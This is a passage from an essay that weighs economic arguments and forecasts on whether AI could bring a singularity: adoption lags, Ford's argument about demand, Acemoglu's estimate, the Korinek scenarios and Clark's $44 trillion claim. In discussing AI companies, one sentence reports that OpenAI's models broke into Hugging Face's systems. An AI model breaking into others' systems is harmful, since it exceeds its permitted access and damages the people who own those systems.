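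The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that adoption was already much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor implied, because doctors, lawyers and programmers were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. That is true, and it differs from electricity, which workers could not adopt on their own. But occasional use by individuals changes an organisation far less than redesigning how it works. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, says businesses make limited use of AI in their core functions and sees "a large gap between exposure and actual use", according to Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*.

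Critics can also argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can help with its own adoption. An AI agent might rewrite a company's old software or learn its procedures from the manuals, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If AI became as flexible as a good remote worker, a firm could give it a job without reorganising anything. This seems to me the right place to look for a break with history, but the argument depends on AI being close to general AI.

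Even then, some obstacles to adoption would remain that a more capable model would not automatically remove. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the price of running some leading models has fallen by over 99%, but unclear regulation, habit and lack of trust still hold adoption back.

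The essay's most serious gap concerns AI companies, which can adopt their own tools as soon as they work, without asking a hospital or a regulator. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore delay the effects of an intelligence explosion, but could prevent one only by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. Some dangers also do not depend on the victim adopting the models, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

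### Ford's argument about demand

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thinks automation could stop a singularity by ruining the economy first. The argument, from his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, goes like this:

1. Automating most routine jobs takes less advanced technology than a singularity does, so it will happen earlier.
2. Workers are also consumers, so mass unemployment will cause a collapse in demand.
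3. Companies with too few customers will stop investing in better technology.
4. Progress will therefore stall before it reaches a singularity.

The first step is uncertain because AI has advanced faster in programming than in cleaning or plumbing. It might automate AI research while most routine physical jobs still need people.

The second step doesn't account for where the money goes. If a company replaces its staff with software and sells as much as before, its owners receive what the staff used to earn. They will probably spend a smaller share of it on consumer goods than the staff did, but they can invest the rest, and investment, such as building data centres, also creates demand. A slump follows only if people want to save much more than companies want to invest, and governments and central banks fail to make up the difference.

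*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives figures for such a shift in the United States. In its most extreme scenario, office and professional workers together earn 31% less in 2030 than they would have without AI. Other workers' gains nearly offset this loss, so total labour income hardly changes, while income from capital is 81% higher. Keeping the income of the workers who lose at its old level would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

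These figures show that there would be enough income to buy the output, but they do not show that people would spend it. The model leaves out whether anyone can buy what the economy produces, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, so it cannot test Ford's second step. Participants in the workshop behind the IMF note expected job losses to weaken household consumption while higher returns strengthened investment.

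Ford's case is stronger if AI replaces many people without doing the work much better. When Korinek and colleagues combine heavy automation with moderate productivity gains and a slow supply of new capital, GDP rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating office and professional workers would then take 84% of the gains, and a government might well fail to do it.

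So far, AI has increased demand. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the IMF expects strong consumer spending and AI investment to support the American economy. A financial crash is a more immediate threat to AI funding. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) reports that the share of highly rated corporate bonds issued by the largest cloud-computing companies rose from under 1% to 10% in the past two years. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, warns that disappointing earnings at AI companies could cause losses around the world. Those losses could cut off research funding even without mass unemployment.

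Ford has identified a way for automation to cause a severe slump, but the slump would not necessarily stop further automation. Governments can support demand with transfers, and they might keep funding AI research for military reasons during a slump.

### Forecasts from almost nothing to $44 trillion

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, made one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by

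0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the whole decade. The method is sound for small changes, and it is a useful reminder that a technology can be impressive at a few tasks without making a country much richer. But he took his inputs from the AI of 2023, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster research. If AI can do four times as much of the work, the answer is four times as large.

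Other forecasts are higher. They measure different things over different periods, so the last column below gives only a rough comparison.

| Forecast | Effect | Rough addition to yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US productivity | 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 |
| IMF paper, European productivity | About 1% over five years | 0.2 |
| Georgieva, world output | About half a point a year for ten years | 0.5 |
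| OECD, productivity in member countries | 0.4 to 1.2 points a year | 0.4–1.2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, US output, modest | 1.6% by 2030 | 0.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, US output, substantial | 8.3% by 2030 | 2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, US output, extreme | 32.4% by 2030 | 8 |

The European figure comes from Tuoi Tre News' *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026). Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely their scenarios are. The scenarios make different assumptions about what AI can do and how much people use it, and also about how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. These are some of the assumptions and results for 2030:

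| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on affected work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of affected work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

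The third row is the product of the first two. For mid-2026, the same calculation gives 14% × 10%, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario therefore requires AI's share of work to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. Chatbots have spread that fast, but whole organisations have usually changed how they work more slowly.

Clark used the extreme scenario in his Bangkok lecture and claimed that the singularity had begun. According to the Financial Express article *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, he said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 and admitted that this sounded far-fetched. Asianet Newsable puts current US GDP at $30.77 trillion.

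Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives its forecast in 2025 prices, so the increase represents real goods and services rather than inflation. Spread over four years, the two figures imply growth of between 9% and 10% a year. In the model, GDP at the start of 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026, which is growth of about 10% a year over three and a half years.

China grew at about that rate for three decades after 1980, but it was catching up with richer countries by adopting existing technology. No economy at the technological frontier has sustained similar growth. Even the 15.4% in the final year is below the 20% that Nordhaus counted as a singularity and about half the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

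The model also cannot produce a singularity, as Korinek and colleagues say. It leaves out important feedback between research and automation, and physical tasks hold research back, so even in the extreme scenario faster research adds less than 1% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030. Anthropic says such a future would probably require recursively self-improving AI, but the model takes the resulting abilities as given and does not cover whether they would keep improving. Some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, and more than one thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Clark's $44 trillion therefore illustrates very rapid economic change but is not evidence that a singularity has started.

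Growth figures for the next year or so will not show which scenario is right. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, which looks like the modest scenario, but the three scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027.

### Early figures on firms, workers and software

Adoption data are a better early guide. In late 2025, 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. But firms that use AI use it for only a few tasks, so both figures overstate how much work it does. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people use AI for only 10% of the work it could do.

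Using AI also does not guarantee higher productivity. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF said that economy-wide productivity gains had so far been smaller than the scale of investment might suggest, according to Financial Express. The J-curve would explain small gains in the early years, but so would the failure of many AI projects.

AI may already be affecting young workers. Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence that employment has grown more slowly in recent years for entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. That evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who reported in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Georgieva, however, sees no apparent impact on the job market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and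 a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom could explain part of the 13% gap.

AI has gone furthest in software, which shows why speeding up one task may not speed up the others. Clark reports an almost tenfold rise in code at Anthropic, but that may not mean ten times as much useful software. A team still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does little to speed up those jobs.
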